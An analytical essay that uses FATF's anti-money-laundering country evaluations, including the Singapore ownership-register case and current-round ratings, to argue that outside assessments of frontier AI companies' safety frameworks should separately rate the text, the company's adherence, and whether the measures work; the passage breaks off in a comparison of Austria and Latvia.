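# Paper Commitments and Real Effectiveness in Assessing AI Safety Frameworks: Lessons from Anti-Money-Laundering Evaluations

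## What can be rated: the text, the conduct and the results

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets international standards against money laundering and reviews how countries apply them. Its reviewers rate each country on its laws and, separately, on the results it achieves. The two ratings can differ widely, as they do for company ownership. Criminals often hide money behind companies whose real owners nobody can identify, so FATF requires countries to make it possible to find the beneficial owner, the person who really owns or controls a company. FATF's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022) combined the evaluations of 120 countries and territories and found that 52% had adequate laws in this area and 9% were substantially effective.

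Frontier AI companies, the developers of the most capable AI models, now publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will keep those models from causing or enabling a catastrophe. Outside groups have begun to score these frameworks, working largely from the published documents, roughly as FATF did when it looked mainly at countries' laws. The country evaluations that FATF and its partners have carried out since 2013 are useful here because the same inspectors rated both each country's written rules and how well they worked in practice.

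### How FATF rates countries

Money laundering is disguising where criminal money came from so that its holders can spend or invest it openly. Anti-money-laundering (AML) measures are the laws and practices meant to stop this. FATF's standard also covers the financing of terrorism and of the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It consists of 40 Recommendations, under which a country should, for example, make money laundering a crime, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and set up a national agency to analyse those reports. FATF had 39 members in 2022, but nine regional bodies apply the same standard, and more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to it.

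A mutual evaluation is a review of a single country. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*, experts from other countries study the country's laws, visit it and write a report, which FATF publishes. The process takes up to 18 months, and the country has to demonstrate that its system works. The report contains 40 ratings of technical compliance, one for each Recommendation. These ratings cover whether the required laws, rules and institutions exist. The report also contains 11 ratings of effectiveness, one for each Immediate Outcome, FATF's term for a goal that a working system should reach, such as confiscating criminal proceeds.

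| Technical compliance | Meaning | Effectiveness | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | No shortcomings | High | Outcome achieved to a very large extent; minor improvements needed |
| Largely compliant | Only minor shortcomings | Substantial | Achieved to a large extent; moderate improvements needed |
| Partially compliant | Moderate shortcomings | Moderate | Achieved to some extent; major improvements needed |
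| Non-compliant | Major shortcomings | Low | Not achieved, or only to a negligible extent; fundamental improvements needed |

When FATF summarizes these ratings, it counts the top two grades on each scale as a pass. The 52% is the share of countries that pass on company ownership law, averaged over the two Recommendations on it. The 9% is the share that pass on the matching Immediate Outcome.

The gap between those figures may partly reflect when the ratings were made. After an evaluation, a country enters a monitoring period called follow-up, when it can earn better legal ratings by passing new laws. FATF included those upgrades in the 52% but took the effectiveness ratings from the original evaluations. A country that scored badly on both in 2016 and passed a good ownership law in 2019 would therefore be counted with its new legal rating and its old effectiveness rating. The wording of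 the scales, if anything, narrows the gap, since a country can be rated "substantial" on effectiveness while still needing moderate improvements, but "largely compliant" on legal ratings allows only minor shortcomings.

Dates probably do not explain the whole gap, because the evaluation reports also describe weak enforcement. Nearly every country kept a register of companies, but FATF found few penalties in the reports for breaking the ownership rules, and most of those did not seem proportionate. It complained more generally that many countries take a "tick box" approach to passing laws and do not focus on results.

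FATF shifted its emphasis from the law itself to effectiveness because, by its own account, experience had shown that laws on the books were not enough. The current round of evaluations, which began in 2024, keeps both sets of ratings and is to run on a six-year cycle, according to FATF's *The 2022 and 2013 Methodologies for Assessing Technical Compliance*; earlier rounds took ten years on average.

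### What a safety framework contains

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes the main purpose of a safety framework as keeping the risks of developing and deploying frontier AI at an acceptable level. These risks are typically catastrophic, involving chemical or biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or loss of human control over an AI system. Companies give these documents different names, including "responsible scaling policy", "preparedness framework" and "frontier safety framework".

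Most AI safety frameworks use if-then rules. The company describes how a model could contribute to severe harm and sets a capability threshold, the level of ability at which that danger would become serious. It then tests its models, and if one reaches the threshold, the company must have particular safeguards in place before going further. For example, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) excerpts a version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework in which a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI undertakes not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the higher "Critical" threshold, it requires safeguards even during development.

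Safeguards fall broadly into security and deployment measures. Security measures protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Deployment measures limit what users can get a released model to do. A framework usually also includes governance rules, which set out who in the company decides, who oversees the decision, and how the policy may change. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve frameworks in December 2025 and found deployment measures and some form of accountability in all of them. Nine contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions for halting a model's development.

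A framework can contain these elements without explaining the reasoning behind them. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compared five of the longest-standing frameworks with international risk management standards. The companies often did not explain how they defined risk, why they had chosen their thresholds, or how a test result translated into the likelihood and severity of harm. Without these explanations, a reader can see that a company has a threshold but has trouble judging whether it is set at the right level.

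METR introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, and the first appeared that September. The practice spread after the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The commitments, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are voluntary. The signatories agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, to explain how they would stay below them and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all. They also agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. Four more companies joined later. By December 2025 METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, and six of the original sixteen signatories, including IBM, Mistral AI and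 Samsung Electronics, were not among them.

Legislators have since begun to build on the frameworks. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires its signatories to supply one. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. This makes a company's own promises legally binding, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation.

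### Three questions about a framework

Someone who rates a framework may be judging whether its text is good, whether the company follows it, or whether following it works.

Suppose a company promises to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons, and to hold back any model that crosses a threshold until safeguards are ready. Anyone can read the document and judge whether it specifies the threshold, the tests and the person who decides. An assessor needs dated records, interviews or access to internal systems to find out whether staff ran the tests before release. Even perfect internal records would not show whether the safeguards would stop someone who set out to misuse the model, so the assessor would also have to see how the safeguards held up under attack. A company can do well on any one of these measures and badly on another. It may keep every promise in a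 weak framework, or publish a demanding one and ignore it under commercial pressure.

Homewood and colleagues distinguish two kinds of outside review. In a compliance review, an independent party assesses whether the company is following its own framework. In an adequacy review, the reviewer assesses whether the framework and its implementation are adequate for mitigating the risks. The Seoul signatories had already accepted a similar division. Their last commitment is to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the adequacy of a framework and the company's adherence to it. The words "if at all" are a large concession, since a company could honour the commitment by explaining that no outsiders take part.

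Adequacy is a forecast of whether a framework would keep risk at an acceptable level if the company followed it, while effectiveness is what the measures have produced. FATF can assess effectiveness because money laundering happens all the time and leads to outcomes that can be counted, such as prosecutions and confiscations. Safety frameworks are meant to prevent certain events from ever happening, and Stelling and colleagues point out that companies are preparing for capabilities and risks that have not yet emerged. A year without an AI-assisted pandemic is weak evidence that a framework works, since most years would pass without one even if there were no framework. For the gravest risks, an assessor will therefore often have to settle for a judgement of adequacy, supported by tests of individual safeguards.

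A text rating scores what a framework says, but may not assess how good its commitments are. Stelling and colleagues, who scored twelve frameworks, acknowledge that documented commitments may not reflect practice and that their study assessed the presence of commitments, not their quality. A high score shows only that the commitments exist. A low score can still be informative, because an outsider has little to hold a company to if it has committed itself to little, or only in vague terms.

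Conduct is hard to rate because few people can see it. Homewood and colleagues describe an imbalance of information between the staff who carry out a framework and almost everyone else, including customers, governments, rival companies, and even senior managers, board members and employees elsewhere in the same company.

### Two kinds of gap

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that many organisations adopt formal structures, such as departments, programmes and written procedures, because society expects them to. These structures bring legitimacy and resources whether or not they help with the work. When they fit the work badly, as they often do, the organisation keeps them for outsiders to see but does its daily work differently. Meyer and Rowan called this gap between policy and practice decoupling. In such organisations, goals shift towards things that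 are easy to certify: "Hospitals treat, not cure, patients." Inspections become rare or ceremonial because a thorough one might expose the gap, and outsiders who depend on the organisation may also prefer not to look.

Meyer and Rowan's argument was theoretical, illustrated with examples, and does not establish that any particular AI company behaves this way. They thought decoupling was more likely where methods are uncertain and outputs are hard to appraise, as in schools and research units, and the prevention of AI catastrophes fits that description well. They did not regard the people involved as frauds, since staff may sincerely believe in a policy and work hard to make things work informally while the written procedure goes unused.

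Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, noted that researchers had mostly understood decoupling as a gap between policy and practice, in which an organisation adopts a policy but does not carry it out. They argued that a second gap, between means and ends, had become more common and mattered more. In this case the organisation carries out the policy, but the policy fails to achieve its purpose. Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong (2022), in *From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations*, make the same point about innovation, where a firm can faithfully implement its research and development policy and still miss its goals.

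FATF's material on company ownership contains something close to an example of countries following a recommended practice without achieving good results. In a sample of 59 evaluation reports, every country with good results used several sources of information to identify owners and did not rely on a register alone. But 84% of the countries that used several sources still received low or moderate ratings. The example is imperfect because FATF also expects countries to keep the information accurate and penalise breaches, and some of these countries may not have done so.

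The two gaps call for different remedies. Closer inspection and penalties can help when a company is not carrying out its policy. If the policy does not work, they only make the company carry it out more thoroughly. Bromley and Powell warned that when organisations monitor activities whose link to the goal is unclear, their internal structures grow more complex, reform never ends, and they often divert resources from their core purpose. A reviewer who checked only whether an AI company had completed its required tests and reports could push the company towards these problems.

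### Matching the two fields

| Question | FATF's ratings of countries | Assessment of AI companies | Gap if the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text good? | Technical compliance | Text rating | None yet: the policy itself is weak |
| Does the organisation follow it? | Part of effectiveness | Adherence | Between policy and practice |
| Does following it work? | Part of effectiveness | Adequacy beforehand, effectiveness afterwards | Between means and ends |

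The match is closest for the text, though FATF's technical compliance ratings cover slightly more than written law because they also check that certain institutions exist. FATF measures every country's laws against one standard that it sets itself, whereas each AI company writes its own framework, so anyone who scores the frameworks' texts needs a standard from elsewhere. Stelling and colleagues took theirs from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

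FATF's effectiveness ratings combine conduct and results. Immediate Outcome 7 covers whether authorities investigate and prosecute money laundering, which is conduct, and whether the penalties they impose are dissuasive, which is an effect on criminals. Confiscation, rated under Immediate Outcome 8, is closer to a result because it takes money away from criminals, but a country could confiscate more every year while laundering grew faster. From a low rating alone, a reader cannot tell whether officials did too little or did a lot with little effect. At an AI company, the first problem would call for enforcing the framework and the second for rewriting it, which is a reason to rate adherence and adequacy separately.

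The two literatures use "compliance" differently. FATF's "technical compliance" means that a country's laws and institutions meet an external standard, and a country can earn the top rating with laws it barely enforces. In Homewood and colleagues' "compliance review", compliance means that a company does what its own document says. A company that ignored its own excellent framework would do well on FATF's kind of compliance but fail a compliance review. "Adherence", the word used in the Seoul commitments, avoids this confusion when the subject is a company's conduct.

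## How inspectors judge whether anti-money-laundering systems work

Before 2013, FATF assessors gave a country a single grade for each Recommendation. That grade could reflect enforcement as well as the law itself, so readers could not easily tell a weak law from a good law that nobody used. The evaluations led countries to pass laws, and FATF credits its work with giving most of them the rules and tools they need. In 2013, FATF added the Immediate Outcomes to its Methodology, the guide that assessors follow, to show whether countries were using those rules and tools.

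### From the choice of assessors to the published report

FATF's president appoints the assessors from a pool of trained experts, and the country under evaluation has no say in the choice. Under FATF's (2022) procedures for the current round, a team usually has five or six members, with at least one expert each in law, finance and law enforcement. The president normally confirms them at least seven months before they visit the country. Assessors must disclose conflicts of interest and sign a confidentiality agreement.

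The assessors start with a desk review of about four months, in which they check the country's laws against the Recommendations and draft the technical compliance ratings. In the current round, they reassess compliance with a Recommendation only if the country has changed its rules or FATF has changed the standard since the last review. They also decide what to focus on during the visit, considering the country's main criminal threats, the size and type of its financial sector, and how developed its system is.

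FATF puts the burden of proof on the country, which then has to send evidence covering all 11 outcomes. Under the Methodology, if the country does not supply the evidence, the assessors can only conclude that its system is not effective. Without that rule, a government could protect its rating by keeping poor records or withholding them, and an AI company under outside review would be tempted to do the same.

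During the on-site visit, the assessors question officials, supervisors and private firms about this evidence. In Singapore, casino operators told them that intensive supervision had put pressure on the industry and strengthened its compliance culture. Foreign governments also comment on how well the country co-operates with them. The cut-off date for the evaluation is the end of the visit, which in Singapore was 18 July 2025. Only days earlier, the government had opened central registers of nominee directors and shareholders, who hold those positions on someone else's behalf. According to FATF's *Mutual Evaluation of Singapore* (2026), the assessors welcomed the registers but could not evaluate whether they worked.

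After the visit, the assessors write a draft and the country comments on it. Outside reviewers from countries other than the assessors' own then check a second draft for quality and for consistency with FATF's standards and past decisions. The assessors and the country also meet face to face to discuss remaining disagreements, but the assessors alone decide which text and ratings to propose.

The proposal goes to the plenary, a meeting of FATF's members held three times a year. The members can overrule a finding or rating only by consensus, and the country under evaluation has no vote, so any other member can block a change. After the plenary approves the report, countries throughout FATF's global network check it once more for quality and consistency. FATF usually publishes it about two months after the plenary's approval. The Singapore report came out in May 2026, more than nine months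 after the visit.

### How an outcome gets its grade

For each Immediate Outcome, the Methodology describes what an effective system would achieve and breaks this down into core issues, the questions assessors have to answer. It also gives examples of information they might use, though not as a checklist. For company ownership, these include known cases of criminals misusing companies, where investigators get ownership information, and the penalties for breaking the rules. The Methodology tells assessors to interpret figures in light of the country's circumstances, and warns that assessing effectiveness is not a statistical exercise.

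The assessors then weigh their answers against the country's risks. Poor oversight of trusts, for instance, matters more in a country that manages a lot of foreign wealth than in one where trusts are rare. The assessors have no formula for combining the core issues. They choose the grade whose description fits, so a pass can depend on whether they consider the improvements still needed moderate or major.

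Assessors rate laws and effectiveness separately, but the legal ratings also inform the judgement of effectiveness. The Methodology says that a country with poor laws is unlikely to have an effective system, and it warns assessors not to assume that good laws produce one.

### Company ownership in Singapore

Singapore is a major financial centre and a hub for forming companies and managing private wealth. Immediate Outcome 5 covers whether a country keeps criminals from misusing companies and trusts, and whether its authorities can find out who owns them. It has five core issues.

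| Core issue, in brief | What the assessors found in Singapore |
|---|---|
| Do the authorities understand the risks? | Reasonably well for most local companies, but less well for complex structures and some trusts and foreign companies |
| Do safeguards prevent misuse? | Some reduce the risk, but several were new, and some high-risk areas had too few |
| Can the authorities quickly get accurate information about companies? | They had quick access in most cases, but there were few checks on accuracy |
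| Can they do the same for trusts? | They could ask banks and trust companies, but there was little verification |
| Do penalties deter breaches? | Enforcement was strong for basic company filings and weaker for ownership information; penalties were not yet dissuasive |

The third issue shows most clearly how a system can exist without anyone knowing how well it works. In 2020, Singapore set up a central register of beneficial owners, run by its company regulator. About 91% of companies and limited liability partnerships had filed their details, and the authorities could search the register directly.

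The regulator relied on company service providers, the firms that set up companies for clients, to identify the real owners and file the information correctly, and did not verify the information before adding it to the register. Over the five-year review period, it did not inspect 45% of these providers, which it had classed as low or medium-low risk. It had audited fewer than 1% of the companies and partnerships on the register and did not aim those audits at riskier lines of business.

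Some entries were plainly inadequate. In December 2024, 4,165 companies, about 1% of the register, named only foreign corporations as their owners, so the authorities had no actual person's name. The assessors did not receive a full count of companies that listed another company as their owner, but about 10% of the entities on the register had a company as majority shareholder, which the assessors took as a sign that the problem was significant. In this case the missing data counted against Singapore, as it should when the country being assessed has the burden of proof.

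The regulator had also received many false entries. In 2021 it received information that someone's identity had been misused to make them a nominee director of more than 200 companies. Investigators found that staff at a service provider had filed false documents, and the regulator cancelled the provider's registration. By 2024 it had cancelled the registrations of six providers for knowingly filing inaccurate ownership information. That year it also began prosecuting 312 companies for not filing any ownership information.

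The assessors called the register's accuracy "questionable" because so little checking took place, but they did not estimate how many entries were wrong. Tracing the real owners for a random sample of entries would have tested accuracy more directly. The register's practical value was also uncertain, since police and other investigators generally asked banks and other regulated firms for ownership information rather than consulting the register.

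The assessors gave considerable weight to their findings on both companies and trusts because Singapore is a financial centre. They were especially concerned about foreign companies that hold bank accounts or property in Singapore but do not count as doing business there and so do not have to register. Singapore itself rated these companies as high risk for money laundering, and businesses filed 9,252 suspicious transaction reports about them between 2020 and 2024. Yet the registration threshold was 50 years old. The assessors also criticised Singapore for planning to audit the ownership information of every wakaf, a type of Islamic endowment that it considered low risk, while other kinds of trust went without audits.

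The assessors rated the outcome moderate. Singapore's laws were part of the problem, because they did not require most companies to verify the identity of the owners they recorded. The assessors rated Singapore only partially compliant with both Recommendations on ownership. The case shows what inspectors learn by looking past the existence of a register, though it is a poor example of good laws with weak enforcement. The assessors told Singapore to introduce better ways of verifying entries, review its risk assessments, and improve its approach to trusts where that review showed a need.

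### What FATF changed in 2022

In 2022, FATF revised its Methodology and procedures and shortened the evaluation cycle to six years. The revisions also base the order of evaluations on the time since a country's last one, the country's level of risk, and the size of its economy and financial sector.

FATF's new Methodology puts more weight on major risks, to stop countries from earning credit mainly in low-risk areas where investigations and convictions come more easily. Singapore's police opened more than 11,000 money laundering investigations in five years, but FATF's *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026) attributes over 80% of them to complaints from victims of online fraud. Far fewer investigations concerned other serious risks, such as corruption and tax crime. The conviction rate was 82%, but most penalties fell on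 low-level "money mules", people who move criminal money for others, rather than on professional launderers. The assessors rated this outcome moderate as well.

FATF also began to rate financial and non-financial businesses separately, so good supervision of banks can no longer obscure poor supervision of non-financial businesses. The 2013 Methodology had one outcome for the supervision of both groups and another for the precautions that firms took. In the new Methodology, Immediate Outcome 3 covers supervision and precautions among banks, other financial firms and virtual asset providers, while Immediate Outcome 4 covers them among businesses such as casinos, estate agents and law firms.

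Each country that needs to improve in key areas now receives a list of required actions and has three years to complete them. Under the procedures in FATF (2022), last amended in June 2026, a country that misses the deadline automatically faces further measures, and FATF may publicly raise concerns about it.

These changes make it harder to compare a country's results over time. In *Singapore has a robust framework for combatting financial crime*, Singapore's Ministry of Home Affairs described the country's 2026 result as an improvement on 2016, achieved under tougher standards. That may be right, but comparing the grades alone cannot confirm it, because FATF had changed both the standards and some of the outcomes it graded.

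### How far to trust the judgement

Different teams may judge similar evidence differently. FATF tries to limit this by training assessors, giving them a common Methodology, and having outside reviewers compare each draft with earlier decisions. Consistency is harder to achieve among the regional bodies that evaluate most other countries. Under FATF's *Consolidated Processes and Procedures for Mutual Evaluations and Follow-Up*, they are expected to use the same or similar procedures but have some flexibility. When FATF announced the new approach, a commentary in AML Intelligence (2022) predicted early problems, especially for these bodies.

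Such checks can catch obvious departures from past practice, but only one team rates each country, so nobody learns how often a second team would have reached the same grade. The Singapore report shows how much room assessors have for judgement. They found that penalties for non-financial businesses were usually too low to deter breaches, but still rated the relevant outcome substantial, partly because the businesses understood their risks better and some were improving their controls. They also found penalties for hiding company ownership too weak, and rated that outcome moderate. The difference is defensible, given the other problems with ownership information, but a reader could not have worked out either grade from the findings alone.

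The plenary's members are governments that assess one another in turn, which gives them a reason to be lenient or to trade favours. The consensus rule is a strong defence against this when a country wants a rating raised, because every other voting member must agree. But the rule also makes an overly generous rating hard to lower, because one friendly government can block a downgrade.

Bargaining could also take place before the plenary meets, because FATF's procedures expect the country and the assessors to gradually narrow their disagreements by then. Much of this is healthy, since countries can correct assessors' mistakes. But the drafts and discussions are confidential, so an outsider who sees only the published report cannot tell whether the assessors corrected an error or gave in to pressure.

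Reliance on the country's own data is probably the more serious weakness. Because the burden of proof falls on the country, it has a reason to produce evidence, but it can also choose which successes to present. Singapore's central bank, which supervises its financial firms, did not keep complete statistics on the scope or findings of the inspections that made up almost all of its supervisory work. The assessors still judged this work reasonably effective, based on its broad coverage and on case studies Singapore provided to show how rigorous the inspections were. A few selected cases can show that a supervisor is capable of good work, but they are poor evidence of what it usually does. An outside reviewer of an AI company would face the same problem if the company chose which safety tests to show.

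Assessors can test a country's account by asking for documents, interviewing private firms and hearing from foreign governments. In Singapore's case, some foreign partners reported bureaucratic delays, and many of the most damaging facts about the ownership register came from Singapore's own figures. A country can therefore hurt its own rating by collecting honest data, though it risks a worse rating if it collects none.

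Researchers, journalists and civil society groups have had little part in this process. *Opening the Door* (2026), a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, criticises FATF for relying on governments, regulators and regulated industries to report on their own performance. Supporters of the closed process say privacy allows frank assessments, but RUSI sees no evidence that secrecy has helped FATF do its job. It argues that independent researchers can supply information on risks and real-world results that official sources may miss. Evidence from outside groups would need checking too, since campaigners and researchers also choose what to submit.

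The UK is trying a more open approach in its next evaluation and has formally invited researchers and other non-governmental groups to take part. In June 2026 FATF's secretariat trained some of them at the Treasury in London, the first time it had given such training to people outside government and industry. They can now submit evidence to the assessors without going through the government, and RUSI has set up a group of experts to do so, which gives it a stake in the new approach. The assessors plan to visit in June 2027, and the plenary is due to consider their report in 2028.

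## What the country ratings show: strong laws and weaker results

By December 2021, FATF and its regional bodies had published evaluations of 120 countries and territories under the 2013 Methodology. When FATF added up the ratings in 2022, countries had done better on their laws than on effectiveness in nearly every area. Some of that gap came from how FATF counted, but the first results of the current round, which avoid that problem, also show a gap.

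### The 2022 count

The percentages below are FATF's overall figures for the top two grades on each scale.

| | Technical compliance | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 85% | 43% |
| Countries that belong only to a regional body | 73% | 14% |
| All 120 | 76% | 21% |

FATF is unclear about what these figures count. Its summary gives 76% as the share of countries that have "satisfactorily implemented" the 40 Recommendations, while a note under the chart describes averages of ratings. The note is almost certainly right, because other charts imply that 29 or 30 of the 120 countries were FATF members, and no whole number out of 29 or 30 comes to the members' 85%. The average country therefore passed about 30 of the 40 Recommendations and between two and three of the 11 outcomes. It still had about ten Recommendations to fix, so it would be too optimistic to read the 76% as meaning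 that three in four countries have their laws in order.

FATF compares the 76% with 36% in 2012 and credits its evaluations for the improvement. The evaluations probably helped, since countries passed many new laws in those years. But grades from before 2013 could also reflect poor enforcement, so part of the rise may have come from moving enforcement to a separate scale.

FATF members and other countries had fairly close legal ratings, at 85% and 73%, but members passed on effectiveness three times as often. Members tend to be large economies with big financial sectors, and can presumably afford more investigators and supervisors. Someone who looked only at the legal ratings would have missed most of the difference between the two groups. Rating AI companies on the text of their safety frameworks could hide differences in the same way if most companies learn to write similar frameworks.

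Results were especially poor where they depended on private firms. Of the 120 countries, 97% had low or moderate ratings for the precautions that banks and other businesses take against money laundering. Large international banks generally understood their risks, but small financial firms, estate agents, lawyers and accountants often did not. Only about 10% of countries supervised these businesses effectively. FATF also found that investigations and prosecutions were rare in most countries, particularly in complex or cross-border cases, and that authorities recovered a tiny fraction of criminal proceeds.

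The Basel Institute on Governance, a Swiss non-profit organisation, has put the average effectiveness score at 28%, but on a different scale from FATF's 21%. The scale can make a large difference. A country with 11 moderate ratings would score zero if only substantial and high ratings counted, but 33% if moderate earned one point, substantial two and high three.

### Why laws came first

FATF's complaint about "tick box" law-making suggests that governments passed laws mainly to satisfy assessors. The best evidence for this in the 2022 report is the timing of risk assessments, in which a country works out how criminals launder money there and which sectors they use. In a sample of 59 countries, nearly two-thirds had finished their latest assessment within a year of the assessors' visit, about a third of those in the last six months. For more than half of the countries, it was their first.

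A government that completes its first risk assessment four months before an inspection probably did so because of the inspection, but the assessment may still be useful. Many governments were starting from nothing, because the round that began in 2013 was the first in which assessors judged whether countries understood their risks. The dates alone don't show whether a government meant to use the document or only to show it to assessors. Either way, officials had little time to move investigators, change inspection plans or warn businesses before the assessors arrived, and FATF gives this as a common reason for low effectiveness.

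Malaysia had a similar problem in the current round. It revised its company law and its guidance on beneficial ownership in 2024, and FATF found its ownership rules satisfactory. But *Malaysia clears key FATF hurdles in 2025 AML review*, in the trade publication RegTech Analyst, reports that several changes came too soon before the visit for FATF to fully assess whether they worked. Malaysia received a moderate rating for ownership. A rating like this partly means that it is too early to tell, but FATF's scale does not distinguish that from a finding that a measure has failed. An assessor of AI companies could make that distinction, since a company may adopt a new safeguard only weeks before a review.

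Time explains only part of the gap between laws and results. Singapore's ownership register was about five years old when assessors visited, but they found very little checking of its entries. Some measures also require different resources from those needed to write a law. A legislature can make money laundering a crime with a single vote, but prosecuting it requires trained investigators, co-operative foreign police forces and courts that accept the evidence, and governments have to fund this work every year.

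### Upgrades to the legal ratings only

Like the ownership figures, the 2022 averages compare upgraded legal ratings with original effectiveness ratings. FATF published ratings from before and after the upgrades for Recommendation 1, under which countries should assess their risks and respond to them, and this gives an idea of how much the mismatch matters. The matching goal is Immediate Outcome 1.

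| Share with a satisfactory rating | Recommendation 1, original | Recommendation 1, after upgrades | Immediate Outcome 1, original |
|---|---|---|---|
| FATF members | 77% | 90% | 83% |
| Other countries | 42% | 70% | 19% |
| All | 51% | 75% | 34% |

The gap between law and results is 41 percentage points with the upgraded ratings and 17 with the original ones. More than half of the apparent gap in this area therefore came from comparing ratings of different ages. On the original ratings, the gap disappears among FATF members, since more of them passed on results than on law, but it is 23 points among other countries. The share due to upgrades may differ for other Recommendations, but these figures are a good reason not to treat the headline gap of 55 points as a measure of how many laws go unused.

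The same arrangement gave governments an incentive to work on their laws first. FATF expected a country to fix most of its legal shortcomings within three years of its evaluation, and the country could earn better legal ratings as it did so. Its effectiveness ratings generally stayed the same until the next evaluation, which could be a decade away. A finance ministry with limited staff could show its parliament a better legal rating within a year or two, but would wait much longer to get credit for better prosecutions.

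It is hard to say how strongly governments responded to this incentive. The rise in legal ratings is consistent with a strong response, but ratings would also have risen if governments had just fixed their faults in the order FATF asked. Without new effectiveness ratings, nobody could tell whether results were improving too. A country that built an excellent financial crime unit two years after its evaluation kept its old effectiveness rating, as did countries that had done nothing.

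Türkiye's ratings show the pattern over a longer period. According to the news site Turkish Minute, Türkiye began the previous round with satisfactory legal ratings on 28 of the 40 Recommendations. By 2023 the number had risen to 39, as FATF reported in *Türkiye's progress in strengthening measures to tackle money laundering and terrorist financing*. Its effectiveness ratings improved much less. *Turkey's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing*, FATF's 2019 evaluation, gave the country two satisfactory ratings out of 11, and FATF gave it three in 2026.

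Counting only passes slightly understates Türkiye's progress. In 2019 it had low ratings for stopping terrorists from raising and moving money and for stopping the financing of weapons of mass destruction. Both ratings had risen to moderate by 2026, which is still not a pass. FATF also changed the definitions of some outcomes between those years.

Those two low grades helped make Türkiye eligible for a special review. Under the previous round's rules, a country could face one if it had at least nine low or moderate ratings for effectiveness, including two lows. Türkiye's 2019 ratings met this threshold exactly. The review could put a country on the grey list, FATF's public list of countries under increased monitoring because of serious weaknesses. Türkiye later joined the list and left it in June 2024 after completing an agreed action plan, but two years later assessors still judged that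 eight of the 11 outcomes needed major improvements.

Outside groups that rate AI companies could easily repeat FATF's mistake. They can rescore a framework as soon as a company publishes a new version, but they may get new evidence about the company's conduct much less often. If they publish ratings of the framework and the conduct side by side, they should date each one.

### The first results of the current round

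In the current round, a country's legal and effectiveness ratings come from the same evaluation, so upgrades have not yet distorted the comparison. The first seven countries in the table come from a ratings sheet that FATF (2026) issued on 26 May. Canada's ratings come from FATF's page *Canada*, which includes the country's September evaluation. The United States figures come from *FATF US evaluation 2026* (Pycraft, 2026), an opinion piece that quotes FATF's December report. FATF has updated its sheet since May, so the table shows early results and is not a full list.

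| Country | Evaluated by | Satisfactory legal ratings, of 40 | Satisfactory effectiveness ratings, of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | FATF and its Asia/Pacific body | 40 | 6 |
| Austria | International Monetary Fund, for FATF | 39 | 3 |
| Latvia | MONEYVAL, a European regional body | 39 | 10 |
| Singapore | FATF | 38 | 7 |
| Italy | FATF | 36 | 8 |
| Serbia | MONEYVAL | 36 | 7 |
| Canada | FATF and its Asia/Pacific body | 36 | 6 |
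| Belgium | FATF | 33 | 2 |
| United States | FATF and two regional bodies | 30 | 9 |
| Türkiye | FATF | 39 in 2023, before this evaluation | 3 |

Seven of these countries are FATF members with both ratings from the current round. Together they passed 90% of their legal ratings and 53% of their effectiveness ratings. Members in the 2022 count passed 85% and 43%. The countries and the Methodology differ between the two rounds, so the change may not mean much. But late upgrades cannot explain the 37-point gap among the seven countries, because both ratings come from the same evaluation.

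Across the nine countries with both totals, the correlation between satisfactory legal ratings and satisfactory effectiveness ratings is also close to zero. The United States has the fewest satisfactory legal ratings but the second-highest number of satisfactory effectiveness ratings, while Malaysia has satisfactory legal ratings throughout but only a middling number for effectiveness. Nine countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and all of them pass at least 30 Recommendations, so laws may still matter a great deal when a country has almost none. Among countries that already have most of the required laws, having a few more seems to have little relation to how well the system works.

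Individual subjects show this more clearly than totals:

- **Supervision of non-financial businesses.** All seven countries on the May sheet had satisfactory rules for supervising businesses such as estate agents and law firms. Only Singapore achieved a satisfactory result.
- **Prosecution.** Malaysia, Singapore and Canada received the top legal grade for their money laundering offence, but only moderate ratings for investigating and prosecuting it. Italy, Latvia and Serbia had the second-best legal grade and satisfactory results.
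- **Company ownership.** Austria, Latvia and Serbia achieved satisfactory results, and all three had satisfactory laws on who owns companies. Malaysia had satisfactory laws too, but only a moderate result. Belgium, Italy, Singapore and Canada failed on both.

The ownership ratings fit the Methodology's warning that a country with poor laws is unlikely to have an effective system. In this small group, a satisfactory law looks necessary for effectiveness but not sufficient. The supervision ratings are more worrying for anyone who judges a system by its written rules, because Singapore's legal grades were barely different from those of the six countries whose supervision fell short.

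Belgium did poorly on both laws and effectiveness. Its legal failures included the lowest possible grade for the Recommendation on new technologies, which covers virtual assets such as cryptocurrencies. Its only effectiveness passes were for financial intelligence and for the investigation and prosecution of terrorist financing. Its other nine effectiveness ratings were moderate, and because none was low, they would not have triggered a special review under the previous round's thresholds. Belgium has six fewer legal passes than Austria but only one fewer effectiveness pass, so ranking the two countries by their laws would exaggerate the difference in their results.

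### Austria and Latvia

Austria and Latvia both have 39 satisfactory legal ratings, of which 14 of Austria's and 13 of Latvia's are the top grade. Yet Latvia passed on ten outcomes and Austria on three.

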